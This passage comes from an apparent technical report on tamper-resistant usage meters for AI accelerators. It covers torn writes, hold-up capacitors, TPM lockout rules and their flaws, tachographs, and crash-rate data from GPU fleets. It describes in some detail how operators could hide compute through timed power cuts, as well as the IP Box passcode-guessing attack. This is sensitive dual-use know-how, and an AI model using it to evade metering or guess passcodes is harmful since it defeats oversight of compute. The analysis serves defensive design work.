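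Weak bits are still a problem with an authentication code, because if one bit of the code is weak, the newer copy could pass its check after one restart and fail after the next. The device should therefore write a fresh copy of whichever state it accepts, and check that copy, before it does anything else. Suslowicz and colleagues' design writes a new copy each time it restores a checkpoint. Quarkslab's *RFID monotonic counter anti tearing defeated* recommends a similar step for cards whose counter has reached its maximum, which is to add zero so that the card rewrites the other slot.

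A counter's encoding can also limit the damage. A Gray code changes only one bit at a time, so an interrupted update leaves either the old number or the new one, provided the memory can change that bit without erasing its neighbours. The same is true of a row of write-once bits with one bit per step. The interrupted bit could still be weakly written, so after a restart the meter should finish writing it or move on to the next one before allowing work.

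### Stopping work before the voltage is too low

In an ordinary shutdown, power rarely disappears instantly. In tests by Ahmadian and colleagues, the supply took about 40 milliseconds to fall from 5 volts to 4.5, when the computer lost contact with the drive, and about 900 milliseconds in all to reach zero. During that decline, a circuit may still be running without enough voltage to write reliably.

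A voltage monitor can stop the AI chip as soon as the supply leaves its normal range, and the meter can use the remaining time to finish its record. The monitor should then block further writes before the voltage falls below the memory's specified minimum.

Reading data back to check a write can require more voltage than the write itself. Tseng and colleagues found that one chip could write without extra errors at 2.1 volts but misread data below 2.2 volts. Two other chips could not read reliably at any voltage below their recommended range. The meter therefore has to finish both the write and the check while the supply voltage is still within the recommended range.

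#### How long power supplies last

Power supplies contain capacitors, which store electric charge and can keep a computer running briefly after the mains fails. TechPowerUp's *Hold-Up Time* reports that one desktop supply lasted 20.1 milliseconds, against a requirement of 17. The supply in TechPowerUp's *XPG Pylon 750 W Review* lasted well under 17 milliseconds.

Server power supplies also need to bridge short interruptions. Vogman (2026) describes designs that quickly detect the loss of mains power and keep the server running through an outage of up to one cycle (17 to 20 milliseconds). Vogman (2020) explains that using larger capacitors to gain another 5 to 10 milliseconds greatly increases a supply's size and cost. Vogman also warns there that a hardware failure or malicious attack inside the power system can leave too little warning for an orderly shutdown.

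*RapiLog* (Heiser, Le Sueur and colleagues, 2013) uses this leftover energy to protect database logs. It holds new log entries in volatile memory and writes them to disk later, relying on the power supply's capacitors to power the remaining writes if the mains fails. This works when the owner wants to keep the data, but an AI chip's operator could disconnect the supply, so a meter needs its own energy reserve.

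#### The energy for one last record

Suppose the meter needs one millisecond to detect the power failure, stop the AI chip and compute an authentication code. It then writes the log entry, followed by the counter. Each write takes two milliseconds at the slow end of the range that Tseng and colleagues give. The memory must already have an erased page, because erasing one takes another two to four milliseconds.

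If the meter and its memory draw 0.1 watts, an illustrative figure, they use 0.5 millijoules in five milliseconds. An allowance of 0.06 millijoules for cryptography, based on the software version by Suslowicz and colleagues, brings the total to 0.56 millijoules.

As Power Electronic Tips' *How to boost output hold up time in power supplies* explains, a capacitor's stored energy is half its capacitance times the square of its voltage. The meter can use only the part above the memory's minimum voltage:

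E = ½ × C × (V₁² − V₂²).

C is the capacitance, V₁ the starting voltage and V₂ the lowest usable voltage. A 470-microfarad capacitor that starts at 3.3 volts and stops being useful at 2.7 volts can supply

½ × 0.00047 × (3.3² − 2.7²) = 0.00085 joules,

or 0.85 millijoules. That is about 50% more than the meter needs. The capacitor holds 2.6 millijoules in total, but two-thirds of it is unusable because the voltage would be too low.

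The meter must cut itself off from the rest of the chip before using this reserve, because an AI chip drawing 700 watts would consume the 0.85 millijoules in about 1.2 microseconds. The patent *Solid-state memory device with protection against power failure* describes a flash storage device that disconnects itself from the host computer when the main supply fails, then finishes its writes on stored energy.

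A higher voltage allows a smaller capacitor. In theory, charging the capacitor to 12 volts and discharging it to 5 volts would reduce the capacitance needed from 470 microfarads to about 14, ignoring losses in the voltage converter. Texas Instruments says its own circuit for supplying "last gasp" energy to solid-state drives allows a reduction of up to 80%.

Capacitors also wear out, and extreme cold can stop them working properly, so the meter should test its capacitor regularly. It should also not let the chip work until the capacitor is charged. Otherwise, an operator could restart the chip and cut the power again before the capacitor was ready.

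#### What backup energy achieved in tests

Zheng and colleagues tested 17 drives, five of which had built-in power-loss protection, such as a large capacitor. Three of those five showed no faults, one lost or reordered writes, and one had both torn writes and wrong bits. All 12 of the other drives showed faults. Zheng and colleagues concluded that designers have to develop the hardware and its control software together.

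The three drives that showed no faults went through 255 cuts in total. Even if the drives were identical and each cut was independent, that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.2% per cut. At that rate, three accidental crashes per chip each year would damage about 350 records a year in the illustrative fleet of 10,000 chips. A manufacturer would need thousands of test cuts to rule this out.

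A reliable last write could also reduce memory wear, as in Memoir-Opt. *ICE* (Strackx, Jacobs and Piessens, 2014) describes a state-continuity system for Intel's SGX that does not need a secure non-volatile write for every update. Many computers already have protected memory outside the processor, but it is small and slow and wears out quickly (Strackx, 2014, *Security Primitives for Protected-Module Architectures*). ICE instead adds a simple hardware component and uses "guards" to store the information that identifies the latest state.

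If a usage meter wrote its total only when the power failed, one failed write could lose the record of all use since the previous start. If the meter instead reserves use in blocks beforehand, the last write only subtracts the unused part of the current block. An operator who sabotages the capacitor only prevents that subtraction, which leaves the whole block counted and doesn't hide any use.

### When only the programming supply fails

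Some memories need a separate, higher voltage for writing. If an operator could disable that supply alone, the AI chip would keep running but its meter could not save anything. No crash or restart would alert the verifier.

Petrie's antifuse variant of the security blocks faces this risk. Several blocks would probably share one charge pump, the circuit that produces the high voltage, so a single fault could affect all of them. If a block granted its allowance without checking the antifuse, the operator could use the same licence again after a restart.

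As with worn-out memory, the defence is to confirm the write before work continues. The block should verify the licence, write the bit, read it back, and grant the allowance only if the bit has changed. It should read from the permanent memory itself, because a cache can hold the new value even if the permanent memory does not.

Timing a write can't replace this check. When Tseng and colleagues lowered the voltage to 1.8 or 1.9 volts early in a write, their example chip aborted the write and so finished sooner than usual. A weak programming supply might also leave a bit only partly written, so if the memory allows it, the meter should check new bits against a stricter threshold than it uses for ordinary reading.

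### Applying the results to AI chips

None of these experiments used an AI accelerator, and it is unclear whether anyone has published a comparable test on one. Testing an on-chip usage meter this way would require a working meter, and Ansari found no prototype.

The physics of weak bits should apply to any meter that uses flash or EEPROM. Antifuses and ferroelectric memory store data differently, so they need their own tests. Failure rates of solid-state drives are a poor guide to a meter's, because drives have large caches and complicated tables of where each piece of data is stored, and a meter that writes a few hundred bytes an hour can do without both.

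Accidental torn writes should also be much rarer on a meter. If the meter spends five milliseconds an hour writing, a crash at a random moment has about a 1 in 720,000 chance of interrupting a write. With 30,000 crashes a year, the illustrative fleet would have one torn write roughly every 24 years. The true rate could be higher if chips tend to crash as jobs start, when they also make reservations.

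An operator, however, can choose when to cut the power and try many times, as the researchers did with contactless cards. A laboratory testing a meter should therefore cut the power at every stage of a write, cut it again before recovery finishes, and read the memory several times at different voltages. It should repeat these tests with a weakened capacitor, and again with only the programming supply disabled. *Tearing Java Cards* (2006) combined experiments on smart cards with model checking, in which software explores the possible sequences of a program's steps. A meter's designers could do the same, as long as their model includes bits that change from one reading to the next.

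## What deployed devices do after an unclean shutdown

The attacks on contactless cards needed careful timing, often over many attempts. Simpler power cuts are a concern for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the security chip whose protected memory Memoir used. The TPM standard treats an unclean shutdown as a possible attack. Most PCs contain a TPM, so its history also shows how this rule affects honest users.

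### A failed guess that a power cut could erase

A TPM stores cryptographic keys, some of which can be used only with the right password or PIN. To limit guessing, it counts failed attempts in non-volatile memory. When the count reaches a limit, the chip blocks all use of those keys, even with the right password, until the count falls or someone resets it.

The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), a revision of the industry standard for these chips, describes how a power cut could keep a failed guess from being counted. Some TPMs sometimes cannot write to their non-volatile memory, so the chip may reject a guess before it can store the higher count. A power cut between those two steps erases the failure, as in the attack on the password checker.

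The standard prevents this in two steps. After a failed guess, the chip stays locked until it has stored the new count, so a power cut can erase one failure at most. At the next start-up, the chip checks whether the last shutdown was orderly, meaning that software had first told it to save its state. If not, the chip adds one to the count, unless the count is already at the limit. An attacker therefore can't keep a guess from being counted by cutting the power, but an accidental power failure also adds a failed guess to an honest user's count when nobody made one.

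A usage meter could apply the same idea instead of reserving compute in advance. It would record each hour after the work, and add a full hour to its total after every unclean shutdown. The largest overcount would then be the same as with one-hour reservations, and power cuts would hide nothing. But the meter would have to follow three further rules:

- Before any work starts, it must durably cancel the mark left by the last clean shutdown. Otherwise the next power cut would look like a clean stop.
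- It must store the extra hour before it allows more work.
- If it cannot store the record for an hour that has just ended, it must stop the chip, just as a TPM refuses guesses while a write is pending.

Some iPhones lacked such a rule. In March 2015 the British security company MDSec described a cheap device, sold as the IP Box, that guessed iPhone passcodes. It entered a guess, used a light sensor to check whether the screen had unlocked and, if it had not, cut the power before the phone stored the failure. Each guess took about 40 seconds because the phone had to restart, so trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would have taken about 111 hours. The option to erase the phone after ten failures gave no protection because the count never reached ten. MDSec thought the weakness might be one Apple had already fixed in iOS 8.1.1, released in November 2014. Apple described that fix only as additional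 enforcement of the limit on failed attempts.

The attacker had no other use for the phone, so the long restart did not protect it. An AI chip's operator, however, loses computing time in every restart.

### Exceptions to the rule

One of the 2019 revision's two exceptions to the basic rule lets a manufacturer leave out the start-up check if an attacker could not practically stop the chip from storing its count. A meter with hold-up energy inside a tamper-resistant enclosure might qualify, but only if tests showed that its last write almost never failed.

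The other exception is for devices that often lose power without being attacked, such as a laptop with a weak battery. Under the basic rule, each power loss adds one to the count, and eventually the TPM locks even though nobody has tried a password. The TPM may therefore keep a flag in non-volatile memory that shows whether anyone has used a password-protected key since the TPM started. After an unclean shutdown, it adds one to the count only if the flag is set, and then clears the flag.

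The order of those last two steps matters. If the chip cleared the flag first and lost power again before raising the count, it would never raise the count. In the standard's order, a second power cut can at worst cause the chip to raise the count twice.

On an AI chip, a similar flag would show whether the chip had done any work since it started. A chip that crashed while idle, or that failed repeatedly during start-up, would have no unrecorded work, so the meter would not need to add any use to its total. The flag would make little difference on a busy chip.

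The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the standard, has published newer versions since 2019. Its *TPM 2.0 Library* lists Version 185, from March 2026, as the latest.

### The flaw in the refined rule

The flag made the rule fairer, but the software that implemented it had a security flaw, listed in the public register of such flaws as CVE-2020-26933 (CVE, 2020). According to the entry, which covers revisions 1.38 to 1.59 of the TPM standard, the handling of unclean shutdowns could leave a chip open to password guessing. Intruder, a security company that republishes such entries, lists the severity as 6 out of 10.

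Trusted Computing Group's *Errata for TCG Trusted Platform Module Library* (2026) describes a fault that fits this entry, although it does not cite the number. The fault is in the reference code, the model software that accompanies the standard. An attacker could exploit it as follows:

1. Software tells the TPM to prepare for shutdown, and the TPM saves its state.
2. The power stays on, and the attacker tries a password.
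3. The TPM fails to set the flag properly, because it has already prepared to shut down.
4. The attacker cuts the power before the TPM has stored the failed guess.
5. At the next start-up, the TPM does not add one to the count.

The chip treated the shutdown as complete before it happened. A usage meter has the same flaw if it refunds part of a reserved block before work has stopped, so any later activity has to cancel the clean shutdown. According to the change history in the 2019 revision, an earlier revision already allowed a TPM to do this by letting any later command nullify the saved shutdown state. A usage meter should be required to do it.

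The processor maker AMD reported a related flaw in the same month. According to *CVE-2020-12926* (2020), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, the TPM reference software might not properly track the number of failed shutdowns. AMD believed that an attacker would need physical access to the device, because the attack involves repeatedly switching the power on and off. That requirement makes the flaw less serious for a laptop that stays with its owner, but the operator of an AI chip already has physical access.

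Both flaws were in code written to handle unclean shutdowns. The basic rule charges for every unclean shutdown, so it needs no record of what the chip did before the power failed. If a meter's designers add exceptions for honest operators, each exception needs its own power-cut tests, including cuts after the meter has signaled that it is ready to shut down.

### When ordinary reboots looked like attacks

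The TPM cannot detect why it lost power, so it relies on the computer's software to signal an orderly shutdown. For a time, Linux did not do this reliably. Zimmerman explained in *tpm*, the note to a change in Linux, that each "disorderly reboot" raised the TPM's failure count and that the chip would eventually lock the user out. The change made Linux send the shutdown command to newer TPMs whenever the computer shut down.

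Another developer asked whether cutting the power would also raise the count. Zimmerman (2017) confirmed in *Re*, a reply on the developers' mailing list, that it would, because the TPM treats a shutdown as disorderly unless it has received the command. Zimmerman asked for the fix to also go into two older versions of Linux, since the bug could lock people out of their TPMs.

The same mistake on AI chips could affect a whole fleet. Suppose the illustrative operator with 10,000 chips restarts each one monthly for maintenance, and after an update the driver no longer sends the shutdown command. The meters would report 120,000 extra unclean shutdowns a year, on top of the 30,000 accidental crashes assumed so far. With one-hour reservations, this would add at most 12 hours to each chip's overcount, only 0.14% of the year. But a verifier who treated unclean shutdowns as suspicious would see five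 times as many of them.

A verifier could recognise this kind of error because it would begin on many chips at once, soon after a software update, and would follow the maintenance schedule. But an operator controls the host software, so it could easily stage the error by deliberately leaving out the shutdown command. It could then hide a few useful crashes among many harmless ones, although it would gain nothing from this under reservation.

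Power losses can also lock devices that depend on a TPM to start. Palo Alto Networks (2023), a maker of network security equipment, warned customers that some of its systems lock after 32 abrupt power losses. A locked system with encrypted drives does not get past the BIOS, the first software that runs at start-up. One without encrypted drives starts in a maintenance mode. Either way, the customer has to leave the system on for at least two hours, after which the count of power losses falls by one. The system with encrypted drives then restarts by itself, while the customer has to reboot the other manually.

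The count on these systems falls by one for every two hours with the power on, so 32 failures spread over a year would not cause a lockout. The failures must come close together, which could happen if the power supply is faulty or someone keeps pulling the plug to clear some other fault. People often restart faulty equipment repeatedly, and a meter that locks as a result makes the original fault harder to repair.

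### How many crashes the lock allows

Microsoft's *How the TPM mitigates dictionary attacks* gives the same settings for Windows 8, where the chip locks after 32 failures and subtracts one from its count every two hours. Microsoft chose 32 so that people would rarely lock themselves out, even while learning a new password. A thief could make 32 guesses at once and then one every two hours, or about 4,415 in a year by Microsoft's estimate.

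The standard requires a period of uninterrupted power before the failure count falls, although a chip may carry over time that had elapsed at shutdown. On a chip that doesn't do this, a crash restarts the two-hour wait. Microsoft does not require the chip to lower the count while the computer is off.

Suppose an AI chip followed these rules, took five minutes to restart, and always ran for slightly more than two hours before the next crash. The count would rise to one at each restart and fall back to zero before the following crash, so the chip could crash about every 125 minutes, or 4,200 times a year, and never lock. If it ran for slightly less than two hours each time, the count would never fall, and the chip would lock in under three days.

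Bursts of power cuts do not raise this limit in the long run, because each crash takes two hours of powered running to clear. Starting from a count of zero, an operator could cut the power 31 times in quick succession without locking the chip, but clearing the count would then take 62 hours of uninterrupted running.

Three accidental crashes a year are far below the limit, so it would rarely affect an honest operator, but a dishonest one could still crash the device deliberately many times without exceeding it. If the meter records work only after it is done and adds nothing at restart, an operator can hide up to one recording interval of work in every 125-minute cycle. For intervals of up to two hours, the largest hidden share is therefore T / (2 hours + R), where T is the time between records and R is the restart time.

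| Time between records | Most capacity an operator could hide without a lock | Most capacity an operator could hide with the lock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 17% | 0.8% |
| 10 minutes | 67% | 8% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 48% |
| 1 day | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The lock works well with one-minute records because hiding much work would take hundreds of crashes a day. It does nothing with daily records, since one crash a day can hide almost everything. However, the frequent records that make the lock effective also wear out the memory.

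The Trusted Computing Group suggests much stricter settings for servers and data centres. A company might set the limit to about 10 failures, and the time before a failure stops counting to 2³² − 1 seconds, about 136 years. In practice the count would then never fall on its own, and a person would have to reset the chip after checking what had happened.

With hourly records, these server settings would limit hidden work to about ten hours per chip between resets. But accidental crashes alone would eventually lock every chip. At three crashes a year, a chip would lock after about three years and four months, and 10,000 chips would eventually need about 3,000 manual resets a year, or eight a day. The Windows settings would allow roughly 1,400 times that crash rate. A sensible limit for AI chips lies somewhere between the two, and choosing it requires figures on how often they crash in practice.

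### Counters that jump ahead

TPMs also use a form of reservation. Software can create monotonic counters in the chip, but a frequently used counter would soon wear out the non-volatile memory. The standard therefore offers an "orderly" counter, which the TPM keeps in volatile memory and saves to non-volatile memory only occasionally.

The reference code in the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2014) splits a counter's binary digits into a high part and a low part. When an increment changes only the low part, the chip updates only volatile memory. When the low part overflows into the high part, the chip also writes the counter to non-volatile memory before completing the command.

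After an unclean shutdown, the chip reads the last value stored at an overflow and sets all the low bits to 1. This gives the highest number the counter could have reached before the next value was stored.

For example, suppose the low part has eight digits, so that the chip stores every 256th value.

| Event | Value in non-volatile memory | Value in volatile memory |
|---|---|---|
| Low part overflows | 512 | 512 |
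| Software raises the counter 88 times | 512 | 600 |
| Power fails | 512 | Lost |
| Chip restarts | 512 | 767 |
| Software raises the counter once | 768 | 768 |

The counter has skipped values 601 to 767, but it cannot repeat one it has already given out. The Bluetooth software also skips ahead after a restart to avoid repeating values.

If the power fails again before anyone raises the counter, the chip reads 512 again and returns to 767. Repeated power cuts therefore don't push the counter further ahead or add writes to its non-volatile memory. A meter that reserved a new block at every restart would wear its memory each time.

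If each step represented a minute of computing, the chip would write to non-volatile memory once every 256 minutes, or about 2,050 times a year, not counting clean shutdowns. A memory that withstands 100,000 writes would last almost 49 years. Three crashes a year would add at most 12.75 hours to the year's total, or 0.15%.

The meter would have to raise the counter before each minute of work. If it did so afterwards, an operator could restart the chip at 767, let it compute for 59 seconds and cut the power. The chip would return to 767 with no trace of the work, because the jump protects only numbers the counter has already passed. The operator could repeat this indefinitely. With a five-minute restart, that would hide about 17% of the chip's capacity, the same share as if the meter recorded every minute without any reservation.

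The code also prevents an operator from rolling back a counter by deleting it and creating a new one. When someone deletes a counter, the chip stores its value if it is higher than the highest value already saved. A new counter starts from the largest value that any counter on the chip has reached, so the replacement for a counter that stood at 5,000 starts at 5,000 or higher. The operator can still make the old counter unavailable by deleting it.

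Other data that a TPM keeps in volatile memory do not get this treatment. After an ordinary reboot or a power failure, the chip marks them as never written. This prevents software from relying on an outdated value, but it means volatile memory would be a poor place to store the hash of a usage log. A hash cannot be safely rounded up or down, so the chip has to write it to permanent memory with every new entry.

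### Meters whose users gain from missing records

A TPM mostly protects its owner against other people. Some regulated devices are more like a usage meter, because the person who controls the power supply benefits from an incomplete record.

Digital tachographs record how long lorry and coach drivers have been driving, so inspectors can enforce limits on working hours. The European Union's technical rules, in Annex IC to Regulation 2016/799, require the tachograph to record an event when its power, or that of its motion sensor, fails for more than 200 milliseconds, except for the dip in voltage when the engine starts. The tachograph stores when the interruption began and ended, which driver cards were inserted, and how many similar events happened that day. It keeps the longest interruption for each of the last ten days on which one occurred, and the five longest from the past year. Enforcement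 officers can read this data at the roadside or when checking the company.

The tachograph leaves an inspector to judge the gap, without locking or estimating how far the lorry travelled without power. This suits a vehicle with one driver who can answer questions, but an operator with 10,000 chips would have about 80 unclean shutdowns a day to explain at the assumed rate. The choice of which events to keep would also need to change. A lorry can keep moving while its tachograph is off, which makes long interruptions the suspicious ones. An AI chip does no work without power, so short interruptions are more useful to its operator, and a meter that kept only the longest ones would discard the best evidence.

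Some drivers have cheated without cutting the power, by placing a magnet next to the motion sensor so that a moving lorry appears to be parked. The EU responded by requiring tachographs to compare the sensor's readings with an independent source of motion data. A verifier could likewise compare the chip's usage record with another measurement, such as the data centre's electricity consumption.

Electricity meters avoid most of the problem because a customer who cuts the supply to the meter normally cuts off the building too, so there is no consumption to hide. The meter mainly has to keep its total, and the EU's Measuring Instruments Directive requires the reading to remain available for at least four months after the power fails. Customers who steal electricity usually bypass the meter or tamper with it. An AI chip needs a similar arrangement, in which it cannot run unless its meter and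 the meter's memory have power.

A player on a gaming machine might gain by pulling the plug after seeing a losing result. GLI-11, a technical standard that many gambling regulators use, requires a machine to return to its state immediately before the interruption, so the machine has to store the result before showing it. Test laboratories check this before a regulator approves the machine, and the casino's monitoring system collects the machine's totals and fault reports. The machine can resume an interrupted game because the outcome, unlike an hour of computing, is only data, which it can store.

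### Operators and stakes on AI chips

An AI chip should differ from a TPM most in who may clear the count after a crash. By default, Windows 8 stores the TPM owner's password on the computer so that an administrator can reset the lock at once. In a data centre, the administrator works for the operator, so if AI chips used the same arrangement, an operator could cut the power 31 times, reset the count, and repeat. A change of owner also sets a TPM's count to zero. On an AI chip, only the verifier, or someone the verifier trusts, should be able to clear the count, and selling the chip should not clear it.

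A computer often keeps working when its TPM is locked. Windows can still start with BitLocker, its disk encryption, if the user has not added a PIN, because the key then needs no password. The Trusted Computing Group permits such exceptions because locking every use of the TPM could make the computer unstable. A locked usage meter, however, has to stop the chip, because otherwise someone could avoid measurement by causing a lock.

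A false alarm could therefore hold up a large training job, because these jobs run on many chips together and the others might have to wait until the operator replaced the locked one. A site-wide power failure would add a crash to every chip's count at once, and several failures during one storm could bring much of the fleet close to a strict limit. Reservation instead counts the lost block as used and lets each chip return to work.

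A TPM's failure count also loses information that a verifier would want, because a count that has fallen back to zero no longer reflects earlier crashes. The reference code keeps separate totals of how often the chip has reset, but those include planned reboots. A usage meter should keep a permanent count of unclean shutdowns and, like a tachograph, record the time of each one. An entry every few months would take very little memory.

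## How often AI accelerators stop uncleanly in normal use

The calculations so far assume that each chip crashes by accident three times a year. Field studies suggest a lower rate for most recent fleets, between 0.1 and 2 unclean shutdowns per chip per year, although one older fleet may have reached 15. The range is wide mainly because operators count interrupted training jobs, not chip shutdowns, and most of a job's chips stay on when it is interrupted.

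### Which stops erase an unsaved record

Large training jobs usually run thousands of GPUs in step, so one failed chip halts the rest. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs at Meta. With eight GPUs per server, that is about nine interruptions a day, or 3,400 a year. Each interruption stops computation on every chip in the job, but very few chips reset or lose power.

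| Kind of stop | What happens to the chip | Unsaved usage record |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted job | It waits while another chip recovers | Kept |
| Software restart | Its program ends and starts again | Kept, unless the count depends on a driver that unloads |
| Chip reset | It clears its working state | Lost, unless the reset does not reach the meter |
| Server reboot | The driver reloads and the server's chips usually reset | Lost, unless the meter gets a warning or keeps running |
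| Loss of power | All its volatile memory goes blank | Lost, unless hold-up energy saves it |

A reset or reboot can also be clean. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers Delta, a university system with 1,056 GPUs. Its staff typically let the remaining jobs on a faulty server finish before they reboot it. The healthy chips would then have time to save their records, though the faulty one might not respond. Google's system for its own AI chips, called TPUs, also gives jobs notice before planned maintenance, according to *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024).

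The same fault can cause different stops at different sites. For example, a contained memory error ends one program but leaves the GPU usable without a reset, according to *Leto* (2026). Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on a South Korean cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs, likewise lists restarting the job as the remedy. On Delta, however, one such error led to a server reboot.

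Estimates of how often a software restart is enough to recover from a failure vary just as much. *Leto* cites figures of 22.7% for failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73% for those in a separate study of 256 GPUs.

### What today's GPUs remember afterwards

Of the NVIDIA counters described earlier, the lifetime memory-error counts and running time survive a power loss, but any server reboot clears the energy total and volatile error counts. GPUs also keep a lasting record of memory repairs. When an A100 or H100 finds an uncorrectable memory error, it marks the faulty row for replacement with a spare, and the replacement takes effect at the next reset. Cui and colleagues put the limit at 512 replaced rows per GPU. Lablup tracked one B200 that accumulated 254 replaced rows over 55 days without reporting an error code. The operators replaced the GPU when its server could no longer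 detect it.

These durable counts could help a verifier judge whether a chip was failing, but none of them measures how much computing it did.

### From interruptions to stops per chip

The Meta figure of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day converts as follows:

1. Over 365 days, it comes to 840 interruptions per 1,000 servers, or 0.84 per server.
2. If each one restarts a whole server, every chip in the fleet stops 0.84 times a year on average.
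3. If each one resets only one of the server's eight chips, the average is 0.84 ÷ 8, or about 0.1.

Salpekar and colleagues also list causes for 678 interruptions. System reboots account for 38 and kernel faults (failures of the operating system's core) for 39, together 11% of the total. If these were the only interruptions that restarted a server without warning, the rate would again be about 0.1 per chip per year. That estimate is probably too low, because some of the memory and device faults on the list would also have required a reset.

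The same paper gives a higher rate for a larger cluster, with one failure every 18 minutes across 100,000 GPUs, or 80 a day. That is 0.29 failures per GPU per year, or 2.3 per eight-GPU server.

Lablup provides a better basis for the conversion because it matches error codes to the required recovery. Its cluster had 63 servers and recorded 17 failures in 55 days:

- Six called for a GPU reset.
- Two called for a server reboot.
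- In two, the machine became unreachable, which probably also meant a reboot.
- Two needed only a software restart.
- The other five included problems such as slow performance.

Six resets of single chips and four reboots of eight-chip servers stopped chips 38 times in total. The fleet's 504 chips ran for 55 days, or about 76 chip-years, so the rate was 0.5 stops per chip per year. If every GPU reset had restarted the whole server, the rate would have been 1.05. With only ten relevant failures, the true rate could be half or almost twice the measured one through chance alone.

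### Other fleets

Delta's newer section has 608 H100s, four to a server. In 146 days, they logged 46 errors of kinds that normally need a reset or reboot: 24 uncorrectable memory errors, 19 errors that the GPU failed to contain, and three in the GPU's onboard control processor. That is about 0.8 errors per server per year over 61 server-years, though some of the errors may come from the same incident.

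The older section, with 448 A100s, did much worse, logging 3,912 errors over 895 days, or about 15 per server per year. This count includes the same kinds of errors, plus those in which a GPU dropped off its server's internal connection. Nearly all came from the control processor. Cui and colleagues merged only repeated messages that came within five seconds of each other, so one breakdown could still count several times.

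Delta's downtime suggests a similar rate. Its servers lost 5,700 hours to GPU problems, and repairs averaged 0.88 hours on the A100 servers and 2.2 hours on the H100 servers. That implies 2,600 to 6,500 repairs, or 8 to 20 per server per year across both sections. If draining let the healthy chips stop cleanly, though, the A100 figure falls to about 3.6 unclean stops per chip.

Results from earlier studies fall within this range. In its 2024 report on training Llama 3, which Lablup cites, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s, or 1.4 per server per year. If 22.7% to 73% of those needed only a software restart, as in the studies that *Leto* cites, then 0.4 to 1.1 per server per year needed more than that.

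*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analyses 11 months of data from two Meta clusters with 24,000 A100s. Crusoe, a cloud company, summarises the paper's result for eight-GPU jobs as one failure every 47 days, or 7.8 a year. This figure includes anything that interrupts a job, such as file system and network problems, so it is a poor guide to how often accelerators reset.

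Zu and colleagues report that 0.08% of Google's TPUv4 machines, which hold four chips each, fail each day. That is about 0.29 failures per machine per year (0.0008 × 365).

| Fleet | What the source counted | Stops per chip per year if the whole server restarts | Stops per chip per year if one chip resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPUv4 | Machine failures | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Delta, H100 | Errors needing a reset or reboot | 0.8 | 0.19 |
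| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | Job interruptions | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| Lablup, B200 | Failures probably needing a reset or reboot | 1.05 | 0.13 |
| Meta, Llama 3 | Job interruptions | 1.4 | 0.17 |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs | Failures | 2.3 | 0.29 |
| Meta research clusters, A100 | Interruptions of eight-GPU jobs | 7.8 | 1.0 |
| Delta, A100 | Errors needing a reset or reboot | 15 | 3.6 |

At 0.1 to 2 unclean shutdowns per chip per year, the illustrative operator with 10,000 chips would have 1,000 to 20,000 a year, compared with the 30,000 assumed so far. Even 15 per chip per year would be well below the 88 at which one-hour reservations overstate use by 1%.

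Restarts can take less than the assumed five minutes. Delta's repairs took much longer on average, and one lasted 23 hours, but the server was down for only two minutes after the contained memory error mentioned above. With 60-second records made after the work, an operator who could always restart in two minutes could hide up to 33% of a chip's capacity, compared with 17% for a five-minute restart.

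### Why the rates differ

Newer chips can have more errors of one kind and fewer of another. Per GPU, Delta's H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as its A100s. Cui and colleagues attribute this mainly to the H100s' larger memory. But the H100s had only three control-processor errors, while the A100s had 3,857. Age may explain part of these differences, because the H100 data come from the system's first months.

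The main causes of interruptions can also change within one company. At Meta, faulty GPU computation used to be the leading cause but fell to fourth after engineers fixed specific faults and isolated bad GPUs. Meanwhile, device faults became the second most common cause, partly because of a firmware bug in storage drives.

There is less evidence on cooling. Only three of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues classified involved cooling systems, thermal contact or temperature sensors. Heat could still contribute to failures recorded under other causes. Cui and colleagues suggest that it may be one reason for the H100's memory errors, since taller stacks of memory are harder to cool.

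Delta's staff noticed that control-processor errors often accompanied demanding machine-learning tests, so a chip that trains large models all day might crash more often than an identical chip running lighter jobs.

Hardware failure rates also differ between sites. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, equivalent to 24–60% a year, and many of those failures needed repair by the vendor.

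A few servers can account for most of the problems at a site. On Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job. In *Don't Predict, Prioritize* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2026), the 5% of servers ranked riskiest from their past failures had 64% of later failures. If servers in such a fleet averaged one failure a year, the riskiest 5% would average about 13 each and the rest about 0.4. Ma and colleagues also found that the exact time of a GPU failure is very hard to predict, so an honest operator may know which servers are likely to crash but not when.

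### Stops that affect many chips at once

Faults often affect more than one chip. On Delta's A100s, 42% of errors in NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs, affected at least two GPUs. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that a rack of Google's TPUs holds 64 chips on 16 host computers. A power failure in one rack could therefore stop all 64 chips.

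A network failure can isolate many servers without switching them off. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites data from Alibaba, where 0.051% of the switches that connect racks of servers had a critical error or crash each month. Such a failure would stop jobs, but a meter on the chip would keep its record unless it depended on an outside counter.

This evidence includes no measurements of site-wide power failures. The lists of causes from Meta, ByteDance and Lablup have no separate entry for power loss, even to a single server. Some power losses may be counted under headings such as "system reboot" or "machine unreachable".

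A rare outage could still account for most unclean shutdowns. If the illustrative operator's site lost power once in five years, all 10,000 chips would stop uncleanly within moments of each other. That would add an average of 0.2 unclean shutdowns per chip per year. If the ordinary rate were 0.1, the fleet would have ten years' worth of unclean shutdowns in one day.

### What field data cannot show

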